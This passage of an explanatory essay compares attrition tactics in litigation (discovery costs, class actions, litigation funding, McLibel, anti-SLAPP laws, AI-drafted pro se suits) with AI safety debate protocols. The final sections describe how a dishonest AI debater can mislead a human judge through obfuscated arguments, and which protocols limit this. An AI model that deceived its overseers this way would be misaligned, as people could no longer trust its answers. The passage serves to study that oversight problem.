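Cases like these are extremely unusual, though they have shaped the reputation of American discovery. In 2009 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, asked lawyers about particular civil cases that had closed in the last quarter of 2008. About 47% replied. *Federal Judicial Center National, Case-Based Civil Rules Survey* (Lee and Willging, 2009) reports the following costs for cases with at least some discovery.

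| | Plaintiffs' lawyers | Defendants' lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost of a typical (median) case, including legal fees | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Total cost exceeded in the most expensive 5% of cases | $280,000 | $300,000 |
| Median share of the total spent on discovery | 20% | 27% |
| Median cost of discovery as a share of the amount at stake | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| The same share, exceeded in 5% of cases | 25% | 30.5% |

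Discovery typically cost each side a small fraction of the amount in dispute. Only about one lawyer in seven reported that anyone had questioned an expert under oath before trial, whereas the cigarette companies had spent 70 days doing so. When both sides had to search for electronic records, the median total cost was $60,000 for defendants and $65,000 for plaintiffs, but 5% of the defendants spent more than about $990,000.

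A similar survey in 1997 found that discovery made up about half of all costs. By 2009, the typical total had barely changed after adjusting for inflation, but the cost threshold for the most expensive 5% of defendants' cases had risen by half. Two surveys are too few to establish a trend. The Bolch Judicial Institute's *National Case-Based Survey of Counsel Regarding Discovery, Electronic Discovery, Litigation Practices* (2019) repeated many of the questions, but 91 lawyers replied, too few to draw conclusions from.

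The 2009 survey of lawyers is strong evidence that discovery is not usually used to wear down opponents. If parties often won by making discovery expensive, its cost would probably cause many settlements. About half of the lawyers said the cost had no effect on whether their case settled. Another 27% of plaintiffs' lawyers and 30% of defendants' lawyers said it made settlement more likely, but only 2% and 3% said the case would not have settled otherwise. More than 60% on each side said the parties had saved money by cooperating. The answers don't rule out that discovery is used to wear down opponents in a minority of cases, and 21% of plaintiffs' lawyers and 15% of defendants' lawyers said cooperation would have saved a lot of time and money.

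Lawyers describe much worse problems when asked about litigation in general than when asked about a recent case of their own. In an American Bar Association survey of litigators, 51% believed that discovery was commonly abused, and 83% believed that costs forced parties to settle cases that should not have settled on the merits. They put discovery at 70% of the cost of cases that did not go to trial, about three times the share that lawyers in the Federal Judicial Center's survey reported for their own recent cases. The litigators may have handled bigger cases, or the worst cases may be easier to remember. Answers about a particular recent case are probably a more reliable guide to how common attrition is.

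Both sides complain of abuse. *The Centre Cannot Hold* (2010), published by the Institute for Legal Reform, an arm of the US Chamber of Commerce, accuses plaintiffs' lawyers of routinely burdening defendants with costly requests, the reverse of what Haines alleged. In the 2009 survey, lawyers who mostly represented defendants tended to want limits on electronic discovery, while those who mostly represented plaintiffs did not. But majorities of both groups wanted courts to do more to enforce existing discovery obligations.

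The 2009 survey also offers some support for the contest model's prediction that a party with more at stake will spend more. One question was whether clients cared about things other than the money in dispute, such as future claims, precedent or their reputation. When such concerns were a defendant's main concern, the median cost was about $33,000, compared with $20,000 when they mattered little, although the sums at stake were nearly the same. The difference was larger for plaintiffs, $40,000 against $10,000. Defendants were more likely than plaintiffs to have such concerns (52% against 33%), as one would expect if more of them were repeat players. But these figures also include clients who wanted something other than money from the case, such as a court order, so they don't isolate the effect of repeat play.

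### Why the successes are hard to count

The surveys cover only filed cases, so they miss, for example, the smoker whom a lawyer turns away because the last such case cost millions. Even a typical cost can stop a small claim. The plaintiffs' median cost of $15,000 is less than a tenth of the median amount at stake in the federal survey, but it is more than the $12,000 for which the typical New York injury claim settled. The two sets of cases are too different to compare directly, but they show how an ordinary cost in one court could make a claim in another not worth bringing.

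Studies of judgments can be even more misleading. The only jury verdict that Lechner or Stern mentions from the eight New Jersey suits went against a cigarette company. Someone who counted only verdicts would have concluded that the smokers' side was winning, when most of the suits had already collapsed. This is an extreme selection effect, and settling weak cases didn't cause it, because the companies didn't settle.

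Intent is also hard to study. Lawyers' discussions of strategy are usually marked confidential and privileged, as Jordan's memo was, so researchers rarely see them.

Researchers could compare judges without knowing anyone's motives. Where a court assigns cases at random, some cases go to judges who limit discovery tightly and others to judges who allow almost anything. If plaintiffs with little money abandoned their cases much more often before the permissive judges, and independent experts found the abandoned claims as strong as those that continued, cost would be the likely cause. This comparison would miss the claims that nobody filed. To find those, researchers would need law firms' records of the clients they turned away, including the strength of each claim, the defendant's name and the reason for refusing.

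## Can rules and funding make up for unequal resources?

A lawyer who turns down a smoker's case has compared the likely fee with the likely cost of the work. Class actions, litigation funding and rules about costs can change that comparison. Galanter expected organising one-shotters to help more than fairer rules would, and experiments with providing free lawyers suggest that representation can change results in some courts. But most of these measures involve another party who also expects to be paid.

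### Pooling small claims

Suppose a phone company has overcharged 10,000 customers by $300 each, and proving it would take $400,000 of work by lawyers and experts. No customer would sue alone. Together they have a claim for $3 million, which is worth $1.8 million on average if the chance of winning is 60%. Each customer's share of the cost is $40.

In an American class action, a few customers sue on behalf of all the others. A specialist law firm usually pays for the case and takes its fee from whatever the class recovers, so the firm becomes the repeat player. This creates a conflict of interest. Suppose the company offers $900,000 and the firm's fee is one third. The firm collects $300,000 if it accepts. If it refuses, it must do another $350,000 of work for a 60% chance of a $1 million fee, which leaves it $250,000 on average. The firm does better by settling, even though the customers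 would get only $600,000 from the settlement, compared with an average of $1.2 million from a trial.

A customer with $300 at stake has little reason to check the law firm's decision to settle, so class settlements in American federal courts need a judge's approval. A settlement is difficult to assess because the judge depends on the two sides for information, and both want the deal. Unless a customer objects, nobody argues against it.

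Companies can also use their contracts to prevent pooling. In *American Express v. Italian Colors Restaurant* (2013), merchants said that proving their antitrust claim would take an expert report costing at least several hundred thousand dollars, while no merchant could recover more than $38,549. The US Supreme Court still enforced a clause that made each merchant go to arbitration alone.

Some lawyers have used these clauses against the companies by filing thousands of individual arbitration claims at once. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with 5,010 couriers. The company's initial fee was $1,900 per courier, or about $9.5 million in total. Because the company owes those fees whether the claims are good or bad, claimants who pool their claims can use the expense to wear it down.

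### Selling a share of the claim

A lawyer working for a third of the winnings may run out of money or patience before fully pursuing the client's claim. A third-party funder, an investor who pays the legal bills in return for part of any recovery, can keep the case going. Funders lose their money when a case fails, so they charge a lot when one succeeds. A funder who puts $2 million into a case with a two-in-three chance of winning might want $6 million if the case succeeds. That is an average return of $4 million, counting the chance of losing, and it may take several years to arrive. If the claim is worth $7 million, the claimant keeps $1 million.

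Funders look for claims worth many times what they cost to litigate, against defendants who can pay. They have good reason to examine the merits, but even a strong claim for $12,000 is too small for them to fund. Funding mostly helps large groups of claimants and businesses with large claims.

The Post Office litigation in England shows both the value and the price of litigation funding. The Post Office had blamed people who ran its branches for shortfalls caused by faulty software, and 555 of them sued with a funder's backing. In December 2019 the Post Office settled for £57.75 million. Legal costs and the funder's return left about £12 million, or roughly £22,000 per claimant. The claimants could hardly have brought the case without the funder's money. The government later set up separate compensation schemes.

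The regulation of funding is unsettled. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court ruled that agreements giving a funder a percentage of the damages were subject to rules that most of these agreements did not meet, which made those agreements unenforceable. In December 2025 the government said it would legislate to reverse the ruling. In the United States, whether a party must reveal its funder has depended largely on the court. New Jersey's federal court has required it since 2021. Defendants want to know whether a funder controls settlement decisions. Claimants have a reason to resist disclosure, because a defendant who knows how much money they have left can work out how long it must hold out.

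### Who pays after a loss

Suppose a claim is for $50,000 and each side will spend $30,000 on it. The table shows what a good claim and a weak one are worth to the claimant, assuming that a winner entitled to costs recovers all of them.

| Rule | Average result, 80% chance of winning | Result if that claim loses | Average result, 20% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side pays its own costs (American rule) | +$10,000 | −$30,000 | −$20,000 |
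| The loser pays both sides' costs (English rule) | +$28,000 | −$60,000 | −$38,000 |
| Only a losing defendant pays both sides' costs | +$34,000 | −$30,000 | −$14,000 |

Under the American rule, the claimant's legal costs use up most of the value of a good claim. The English rule leaves the claimant more on average but doubles the loss if the claim fails, and the defendant can increase that loss by spending more. If the defendant spends $200,000 instead of $30,000, losing costs the claimant $230,000, and even the good claim is worth −$6,000 on average.

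The one-way rule in the last row removes that threat. Under American civil rights law, which works roughly this way, a losing claimant generally pays the defendant's lawyers only if the claim was frivolous. But the rule also makes weak claims cheaper to bring, so a defendant may face more of them.

### McLibel and equality of arms

Funders and contingency-fee lawyers are paid from winnings, and a defendant who wins usually receives no money to share. Helen Steel and David Morris were in this position when McDonald's sued them for libel in 1990. Steel earned about £65 a week in a bar, and Morris was an unemployed single father. Both were associated with London Greenpeace, a small group unconnected to Greenpeace International. The group had handed out a leaflet blaming McDonald's for hunger, deforestation, ill health, cruelty to animals and poor working conditions.

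The European Court of Human Rights set out the facts of the case, known as McLibel, in *Steel and Morris v. the United Kingdom* (2005). McDonald's hired seven private investigators to attend the group's meetings and sued five people. It dropped its claims against the three who apologised, but Steel and Morris refused to apologise. English law required them to prove that the leaflet's factual statements were true, and legal aid did not cover libel.

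The trial took 313 court days over two and a half years, the longest in English history. The judge heard 130 witnesses and had about 40,000 pages of documents. McDonald's had experienced libel barristers throughout and reportedly spent more than £10 million. Steel and Morris raised about £40,000 in donations. Volunteer lawyers drafted their first pleadings and occasionally appeared for them, but Steel and Morris represented themselves at every hearing about the truth of the leaflet.

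Steel and Morris's lack of money and training put them at a disadvantage in several ways. McDonald's supplied free daily transcripts until the pair refused to promise not to publicise them. They then bought cheaper copies that arrived three weeks late, and they said the delay made it harder to question witnesses. A sworn statement from an unrelated housing case suggested that Morris had helped to produce the leaflet. His solicitor wrote to say this was a drafting error, but Steel and Morris didn't realise until too late that the court could not accept the letter as evidence. They also dropped six of their seven arguments in an appeal during the trial because they wrongly believed they could raise them again afterwards.

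The judge found it untrue that McDonald's had caused starvation or destroyed rainforest. But he also found that its advertising exploited children, that it was responsible for cruelty to some of the animals used in its food, and that its British company paid low wages. The Court of Appeal later accepted the leaflet's warning that eating enough of the food could bring a real risk of heart disease. It reduced the damages from £60,000 to £40,000 for Morris, with Steel liable for £36,000. McDonald's did not ask for its legal costs and, by 2005, had not tried to collect the damages.

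Steel and Morris had also argued that the suit was an abuse of the courts. The Court of Appeal disagreed, saying that large companies have the same right as individuals to bring a claim, and that judges cannot abandon a case because it is complicated. This is a reasonable objection to any rule that blocks suits by the rich, since a false accusation may have harmed the company.

The Strasbourg court had to decide whether the state should have helped the defendants. Equality of arms, part of the right to a fair trial, means that each side must get a reasonable chance to present its case without being at a substantial disadvantage. It does not require equal spending. Whether a party needs legal aid depends on what is at stake, how complicated the case is and how well the party can manage alone. In an earlier libel case, the court had found no violation where an educated journalist without legal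 aid had to prove one main allegation in a trial of about two weeks.

The British government argued that Steel and Morris had managed well. It said they had proved many of the leaflet's claims, and that the judges had given them so much freedom that their evidence and arguments took up most of the trial. The court replied that the trial was long partly because they were inexperienced, and that neither patient judges nor occasional volunteers could replace an experienced lawyer who knew the case. The court ruled unanimously that the lack of legal aid had made the trial unfair, but it did not find that lawyers would have changed the result.

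The court also found a violation of the right to free expression. It accepted that a multinational may sue for libel and that defendants may have to prove that what they published is true. But it held that a state that allows this must make the procedure reasonably fair. It also found the damages too high for people on such low incomes, given that McDonald's had not shown any financial loss. The court awarded Steel and Morris €35,000 between them, plus costs.

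The ruling did not lead to lawyers for everyone in Steel and Morris's position. According to Statewatch's *UK*, the minister Lord Falconer told the House of Lords that the government did not intend to extend legal aid to defamation cases generally. Steel and Morris were unusual defendants. They had little property to lose and wanted to publicise their cause, and they held out against an opponent that spent about 250 times as much as they did. The three who apologised don't appear in any count of judgments, but they are probably a better guide to what most people would do.

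### Suits meant to silence critics

Borg-Barthet and Farrington, in *The EU's Anti-SLAPP Directive*, define strategic lawsuits against public participation, or SLAPPs, as abusive suits whose purpose or effect is to suppress public participation. Such suits can succeed by attrition alone. McLibel shows how hard the label is to apply. The suit put enormous pressure on two critics, but McDonald's proved that some of what they had distributed was false.

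Many American states have laws against SLAPPs, and California's, passed in 1992, is among the best known. A defendant can ask the judge to strike out a claim that arises from speech on a public issue. Discovery normally stops, and the plaintiff must show enough evidence to have a real chance of winning. If the plaintiff can't, the judge dismisses the claim and the plaintiff pays the defendant's legal fees. This makes a baseless suit much less threatening to a critic, who may need $20,000 for the motion instead of $150,000 to reach a verdict, and who gets the $20,000 back if the motion succeeds.

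An early test can also stop valid claims. Suppose judges dismiss 90% of abusive suits and mistakenly dismiss 10% of valid ones. If 60 of every 100 suits against critics are abusive, the law stops 54 abusive suits and 4 valid ones. If only 10 are abusive, it stops 9 abusive suits and 9 valid ones. Nobody has reliable figures for the real proportions.

Libel claimants are particularly exposed to this kind of mistake, because the evidence of what a publisher knew is often in the publisher's own files. California judges can allow some discovery if the claimant asks for it and shows good reason. In 2015 Washington's supreme court struck down that state's law because it made judges weigh evidence that the claimant had a right to put before a jury. The defendant can also be the stronger side. A large media company can file the same motion against a private person, who then risks paying the company's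 lawyers. In California a defendant whose motion fails can appeal at once and hold up the case, so a motion meant to prevent attrition can be used to wear the claimant down.

The European Union's directive of April 2024 is more cautious. It covers civil suits with a cross-border element and lets courts dismiss manifestly unfounded claims early, make claimants provide security for the defendant's costs, and penalise abusive suits. The high threshold for early dismissal protects valid claims, but a partly justified suit like McDonald's would probably survive too. Agence Europe's *No EU Member State has met transposition deadline for Anti-SLAPP Directive* notes that the directive is called the "Daphne Law" after Daphne Caruana Galizia, a Maltese journalist who was facing 48 abusive legal actions when she was murdered in 2017.

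Every EU member state except Denmark, which has an opt-out, had to apply the Anti-SLAPP Directive by 7 May 2026 (van Houtert and Pasqua, *Status of the Anti-SLAPP Directive Transpositions at the 7 May 2026 Deadline*, 2026). Many did not, and in July the European Commission began proceedings against 14 states, including Germany, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands, according to IPI, a press freedom organisation. The Commission's letters are the first stage of the process and give each state two months to respond (EAPIL, *Commission Opens Infringement Proceedings Over Anti-SLAPP Directive Transposition*, 2026).

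States that did act often disappointed campaigners. France issued a decree on 30 April, which *Transposition de la directive anti-SLAPP en droit français* (Granchet, 2026) presents as a disappointment for defenders of free expression. Croatia's parliament passed a law in June that left out criminal complaints, and opposition politicians warned that suits would move to the criminal courts (Delač, 2026, *Izglasan zakon protiv SLAPP tužbi*). Italian campaigners say their government's decree leaves nine in ten cases without protection (OBCT, *SLAPP, il Governo recepisce la direttiva contro le azioni legali temerarie*). Austria still had only a draft at the end of November. Press freedom groups welcomed its protection against purely domestic suits but asked for tougher penalties and protection in criminal cases (Komarova, 2026, *Austria*).

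### Cheaper drafting for everyone

AI chatbots can now give people without lawyers the kind of drafting help that volunteer barristers gave Steel and Morris. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) studied more than 4.5 million American federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' suits. The share in which at least one side had no lawyer stayed near 11% for almost two decades, then rose to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. There were 41,490 of these cases that year, up from an average of 23,210 before 2023. Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs, and it was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where a person can start a case with a fairly standard document.

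Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that household debt and reduced enforcement by federal agencies could also explain the rise in filings by plaintiffs without lawyers, and that software for detecting AI text is unreliable. Shah and Levy accept that they cannot prove AI caused the rise. But their detector flagged only one of 800 complaints from before 2023, compared with 18% of those from early 2026, so false alarms are unlikely to explain much of the increase in flagged complaints. Hardship also seems a weak explanation, because Cohen-Sasson (2026) found in *The New Pro Se* that as these filings surged, the share of plaintiffs without lawyers who obtained a fee waiver for low income fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. AI is probably responsible for a good part of the rise, though the new plaintiffs may not be the poorest.

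There is little sign that plaintiffs without lawyers win more often when they use AI. Cohen-Sasson compared complaints whose style suggested AI drafting with other complaints by people without lawyers. The AI-style complaints cited more law, but judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others. This doesn't show that AI made anyone's case worse. The difference could be another selection effect, because people with weaker claims may be more likely to use AI, or AI may lead people to sue when they would otherwise have given up.

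Win rates also leave out settlements, which are part of the benefit. Among cases that ended within 180 days, Shah and Levy found that about a fifth settled, both before and after the chatbots arrived. Because there were far more cases, the number of settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to over 900. Some of those plaintiffs presumably received money they were owed, but others may have been paid because the defendant did not want to pay for a defence.

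Courts' workload has grown faster than the number of cases. A case involving someone without a lawyer now produces 23.3 filings, orders and other docket entries in its first 180 days, up from 16.9. Cases with lawyers on both sides went from 18.2 to 22.5, so lawyers may be using AI too. Opponents of people without lawyers also pay more. Strom (2026), in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, reports that large law firms now regard AI-assisted plaintiffs as a costly new kind of opponent. If a demand that cost $1,000 to write now costs $50 but still costs $20,000 to answer, the ratio of answering cost to writing cost, which makes attrition possible, rises from 20 to 400. It falls again only if AI also makes answering cheaper.

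Repeat players can use cheap drafting on a much larger scale. In The New York Times' *It's Easier Than Ever for Debt Collectors to Take Consumers to Court* (2026), the Stanford law professor David Freeman Engstrom says technology has lowered the cost of each extra suit, so debt buyers can profit from smaller debts. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026) reports that in the four states with data, one company, LVNV Funding, filed nearly five times as many cases in 2025 as in 2019. It is unknown how much of this increase comes from AI. Fewer than 4% of people sued for debt have a lawyer, and a chatbot can't help borrowers who never answer the complaint.

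A court can protect such a borrower by checking the claim before it enters a default judgment. Virginia and Washington passed laws in 2026 that require debt collectors to file better proof and courts to verify it. But research in three states with similar rules found that courts may not be examining the documents thoroughly. The Los Angeles Superior Court is testing AI to help its staff with this work. The Pew Charitable Trusts report that in early evaluations the AI reduced errors by 53% and the time taken by a third.

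## What debate theory promises when one AI has more compute

The designers of an AI debate can choose every rule in advance, whereas court reformers can only adjust rules that are mostly inherited. The designers can therefore look for rules under which the honest debater wins even when its opponent has far more compute. Supporters of debate think such rules exist, because the honest side needs to expose only one flaw in its opponent's argument. Critics reply that finding that flaw may take more compute than the honest side has.

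The proponents and critics of AI debate overlap. Paul Christiano helped propose it in 2018 and helped describe its most serious weakness two years later, and Geoffrey Irving has worked on several of the repairs. Their arguments are mostly theorems about idealised debaters, and each theorem holds only under conditions that determine how much compute each side needs.

### Perfect play and what it costs

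Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with modest abilities can settle extremely hard questions if both debaters play perfectly. One of their examples is counting the primes up to some limit. The judge can check whether a single number is prime but doesn't have time to check them all.

For example, there are six primes up to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but a dishonest proposer, the debater that states and defends an answer, claims there are seven. The challenger, which disputes the answer, asks for the count in each half of the range. The two counts have to add up to seven, so at least one is false. The proposer gives four for 1 to 8, which is right, and three for 9 to 16, which is one too many. The challenger picks 9 to 16 and asks the proposer to split it again. After four splits only one number is left, perhaps 15, and the judge sees that 15 isn't prime.

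Each doubling of the limit adds one split, so for a limit of 2^200 the judge follows 200 splits and tests one number. The challenger's job is much harder because it has to know which half contains the false count at each split. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps for a limit of 2^n, so the work doubles every time n rises by two and reaches about 10^30 steps when n is 200. A challenger that can't do this work has to guess at every split, and may have only one chance in 2^200 of ending at a false claim.

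The theorem assumes both debaters have unlimited compute, so it doesn't cover debates where one has more than the other. Irving and colleagues called the theorem an analogy and did not expect practical AI systems to reach this standard.

### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols meant to remove the need for exponential computation. The honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, however many the dishonest debater uses. This means the honest debater's work grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.

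In the simplest protocol the proposer writes out every step of a computation, the challenger names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Suppose a charity qualifies for a grant if it spent at least $500 on education. The debaters have agreed to go through its payments in order, decide whether each one counts, and keep a running total. The true total is $470, but a dishonest proposer claims that the charity qualifies and writes this:

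| Step | Payment | Counts as education? | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 for textbooks | Yes | $200 |
| 2 | $150 for van repairs | No | $200 |
| 3 | $180 for a tutor | Yes | $380 |
| 4 | $120 for a staff party | Yes | $500 |
| 5 | $90 for exam fees | Yes | $590 |

The challenger works through the same five payments, compares its results with the proposer's, and names step 4. The judge looks at that line, decides that a staff party isn't education, and rules for the challenger. The challenger would have lost if it had named step 5, because exam fees do count and $590 does follow from $500.

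A dishonest debater with a billion times more compute would do no better. As the proposer, it can't reach $500 without writing at least one line that the judge would reject. As the challenger facing an honest list that ends at $470, it can't name a bad line because there isn't one. If there were a million payments, the honest debater would need about a million steps, but the judge would still check only one line.

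Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this debate with cross-examination, because the judge and the debaters can also question separate copies of a debater, and these copies can't see the rest of the debate. The copies can't coordinate their answers, so a debater that lies risks contradicting itself.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Debate is efficient with your time* that the judge needs to read only 23 bits when the debate is about a computation with about a million simple logical steps. Twenty bits identify the disputed step, and the other three give its result and its two inputs. But the paper again allows the debaters unlimited compute for the hardest problems it covers.

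The protection against a stronger opponent holds only if the proposer can write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check one by one, given enough time, and the challenger can work through all of it. Both must also predict very accurately how a person would judge any step, since they can't ask the judge about each one.

People disagree about many judgments, so another version of the protocol lets the debaters state probabilities. In an example from the 2023 paper, one AI, the proposer, reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out one study and estimates that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in that study's methods. If the challenger objects, human raters examine the study, and the proposer wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

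This works only if small errors in the estimates can't add up to a different conclusion. A number called K measures this risk. If every estimate is off by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer can shift by at most K points. The number of human judgments needed to settle an objection doesn't depend on the length of the argument, but it grows with the square of K. With the constants used in the proof, settling an objection takes nearly 20 million judgments even when K is 1. A practical version could presumably accept rougher estimates, but it might still need a great many judgments.

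### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

The requirement to write out and check the whole argument excludes obfuscated arguments, the case that worries critics most. An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion, with a flaw that neither debater can feasibly find. Barnes and Christiano described the problem in *Debate update* in 2020, after running debates between people.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 is prime anyway, divides the range of possible factors into intervals, and claims that each one contains no factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but it would have to factor the number to say which, and it has far too little compute to do that. If it picks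 an interval at random, the dishonest debater divides that interval further, and the honest debater will almost certainly end up disputing a true statement.

The dishonest debater in this example doesn't need more compute than its opponent, and neither debater knows where the flaw is. In litigation, a demand that is cheap to make and expensive to answer favours whoever can afford to continue, but here neither debater has enough compute to answer. Giving the honest debater equal compute, as Irving and colleagues did by having a system debate a copy of itself, therefore doesn't solve the problem.

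A judge who distrusted every argument too long to check in full would also distrust honest ones, and Barnes and Christiano could find no reliable difference between long honest arguments and long dishonest ones. One of their honest arguments, about physics, already contained around 30 claims when less than half of it had been written out. If an argument needs all of 30 independent claims to be true, its conclusion has a 74% chance when each claim has a 99% chance of being true, but only a 29% chance when each has a 96% chance. The judge would have to tell 99% from 96% on claims about an unfamiliar subject, while one debater insists that flaws are rare and the other that there must be one somewhere.

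The factoring example is artificial, and an honest debater might persuade the judge that searching for factors is a suspicious way to argue. The physics debates were more troubling, because Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they had been studying. The debater picks a related claim that would be true if the false answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true anyway. It asserts the claim, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats the process. After enough repetitions, the debater has probably collected several false premises, without knowing which they are, and can use them to defend almost anything.

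Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the honest debater's compute is limited, people can essentially trust only the conclusions it could have checked with that compute. They made exceptions for arguments short enough to search and for arguments that fail only if they contain many flaws. In the second case, a random check would have a fair chance of finding a flaw. Doubly-efficient debate covers the short arguments. It would require a dishonest debater to write out its whole search for factors, which the debater couldn't do and its opponent couldn't check.

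This is a heavy restriction, because an AI that wrote a large piece of software would have to document how and why every line works before anyone could challenge it. The original appeal of debate was that two AI systems could go straight to the disputed detail.

### Making obfuscation unprofitable

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, found a way to keep that advantage for some arguments. The prover breaks its claim into smaller ones, as before. Its opponent, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true, but doesn't have to say which is false. The prover then chooses one of the smaller claims and bets that the estimator's probability is too high or too low.

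Suppose a dishonest prover supports a false conclusion with ten claims, all of which must be true for the conclusion to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater can identify it. The estimator rates the conclusion as false but gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. These estimates are consistent because the false claim could be any of the ten.

The prover picks a claim and bets that 90% is too low. Its reward or penalty is proportional to the size of the estimator's error. The prover gains 0.1 when the claim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 when it is false. On average it gains nothing, whichever way it bets. It can do better only if it knows something about where the flaw is, and in an obfuscated argument nobody does.

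In the full protocol, the prover breaks claims down over several rounds, with a bet in each, and a human judges the last claim. The estimator also has to keep its estimates consistent from round to round, since the prover can win by betting on any change in them.

This puts an honest prover at a disadvantage. Suppose the conclusion is true and so are all ten claims. A dishonest estimator can still say that the conclusion is false and that each claim has a 90% chance of being true. The honest prover bets that 90% is too low and wins 0.1, a small penalty for an opponent that was completely wrong about the conclusion. The protocol therefore protects an honest prover only if its argument is stable, which means that small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. In a stable argument, if each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most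 a probability ρε of being wrong. ρ is 10 for a chain of ten claims that must all be true, and lower for an argument whose conclusion can still hold when some claims are wrong.

The guarantees on compute also differ between the two roles. An honest prover with a stable argument can win against an estimator of any strength, provided it can answer all the smaller claims itself. An honest estimator has no such protection. It needs more compute than the dishonest prover it faces. In the theorem, the size of the estimator's computation, which may consult the prover's own strategy at every step, grows in proportion to

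q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²

where q is the number of claims in each round, n is the length of the question, d is the number of rounds, and η is the average gain that the estimator is prepared to concede. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as comparable to the opponent's effort, which is fair if q is very small. The factor 2^(3q) is 64 when q is 2, but more than a billion when q is 10. Nothing in the theorem protects an honest estimator from a prover with much more compute than it has.

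The honest estimator's strategy also depends on its opponent's. The proof fixes the prover's strategy and starts with an estimator that considers every combination of answers equally likely. It then adjusts the estimator's probabilities whenever the prover could tell them from the truth. After a limited number of adjustments, the prover can no longer gain much. But if the prover changed its strategy, the adjustments would have to start again. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other chooses the best reply.

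The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but nobody could build one by following the proof's steps, because each adjustment requires knowing the true answers. Training would have to find the estimator another way. The guarantee is an average over many questions, so an honest estimator can still lose on a particular one. The definition of stability in an earlier version of the paper caused an error in the main theorem. Three researchers found and corrected the error, and became co-authors.

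### Rejecting fragile arguments

Two of those researchers led the next paper, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026). It presents a simpler protocol with stronger guarantees for the same class of stable arguments.

The proposer again breaks its answer into smaller claims and says whether each is true. The challenger can object that the argument is too fragile, and if the objection is correct, the proposer loses immediately. Otherwise the challenger picks one claim at random for the next round, so it never has to work out which claims are false.

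In one of their examples, an AI justifies a statistical assumption by pointing out that most published papers support it. Suppose it says that 66 of 99 papers do. If most of the 99 actually don't, at least 17 of those 66 must be flawed or misreported, so a challenger that picks one of the 66 at random has about a one-in-four chance of finding a bad one. If the AI instead says that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, a single bad paper would reverse the majority, and the challenger would have only a one-in-50 chance of finding it. The rules therefore let the challenger reject the argument as too fragile.

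Fractional block sensitivity makes this idea exact. Each claim gets a weight of zero or more, such that any group of claims whose failure would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity, again called ρ, is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. With 66 supporting papers, each needs a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50, each needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 50. The challenger picks claims with probabilities proportional to their weights. If the conclusion is false, the challenger has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false claim.

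That false claim becomes the subject of the next round, and the proposer has to defend it with another argument that isn't too fragile. After d rounds a human judges a single claim, and the challenger has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of having exposed the lie. If the rules limit ρ to 4 and there are three rounds, that chance is at least one in 64. Repeating the debate 300 times would take 300 human judgments and expose a false answer about 99% of the time. If every claim rested on 99 others, checking all the claims at the bottom would take 970,299 judgments.

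Honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters: it is the best policy whatever the other one does. An honest proposer with a suitable argument wins every debate. An honest challenger has at least the stated chance of exposing a false answer on every question, not just on average. A dishonest proposer gains nothing from having a thousand times more compute, because the challenger chooses at random and doesn't need to outthink it.

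These guarantees depend on demanding conditions. Everyone must accept the rule that combines the smaller claims, such as a majority vote, and a person must be able to see easily that the claims bear on the conclusion. The honest proposer must be able to answer every claim it relies on. It must also find an argument that is robust at every level. A proposer that knows the right answer can therefore lose if its only argument is fragile. Mathematical proofs are usually fragile, since one false step can ruin them. The prover-estimator paper suggests checking mathematical claims with proof-checking software and using debate only for matters of evidence.

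Li and colleagues also proved that their protocol is close to the best possible for these arguments. Any protocol that uses human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers needs a number of questions that grows in proportion to ρ^d, even if the challenger is honest and helps the judge. To do better, researchers would have to assume something about how people reach their judgments, and it isn't obvious what they could safely assume.

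| Protocol | Compute the honest debater needs | Compute the dishonest debater may have | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate (2018) | Possibly exponential | Unlimited | Both sides play perfectly |
| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | Enough to work through the whole argument | Unlimited | A person could check every written step |
| Prover-estimator debate (2025), honest prover | Enough to answer every smaller claim | Unlimited | The argument is stable |
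| Prover-estimator debate (2025), honest estimator | More than the prover has | Less than the estimator has | Few claims per round, and the guarantee is an average |
| Block-sensitivity debate (2026), honest proposer | Enough to answer every smaller claim | Unlimited | The argument is stable |
| Block-sensitivity debate (2026), honest challenger | Enough to measure fragility and pick a claim | Unlimited | About ρ^d debates for each question |

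So the supporters are right that good rules can protect an honest debater from a much stronger opponent, but only if the argument is short enough to check in full or robust enough to hold despite some errors. Barnes and Christiano had allowed these two exceptions, and their objection still applies to arguments that are both long and fragile.

### The right verdict and a choice of evidence

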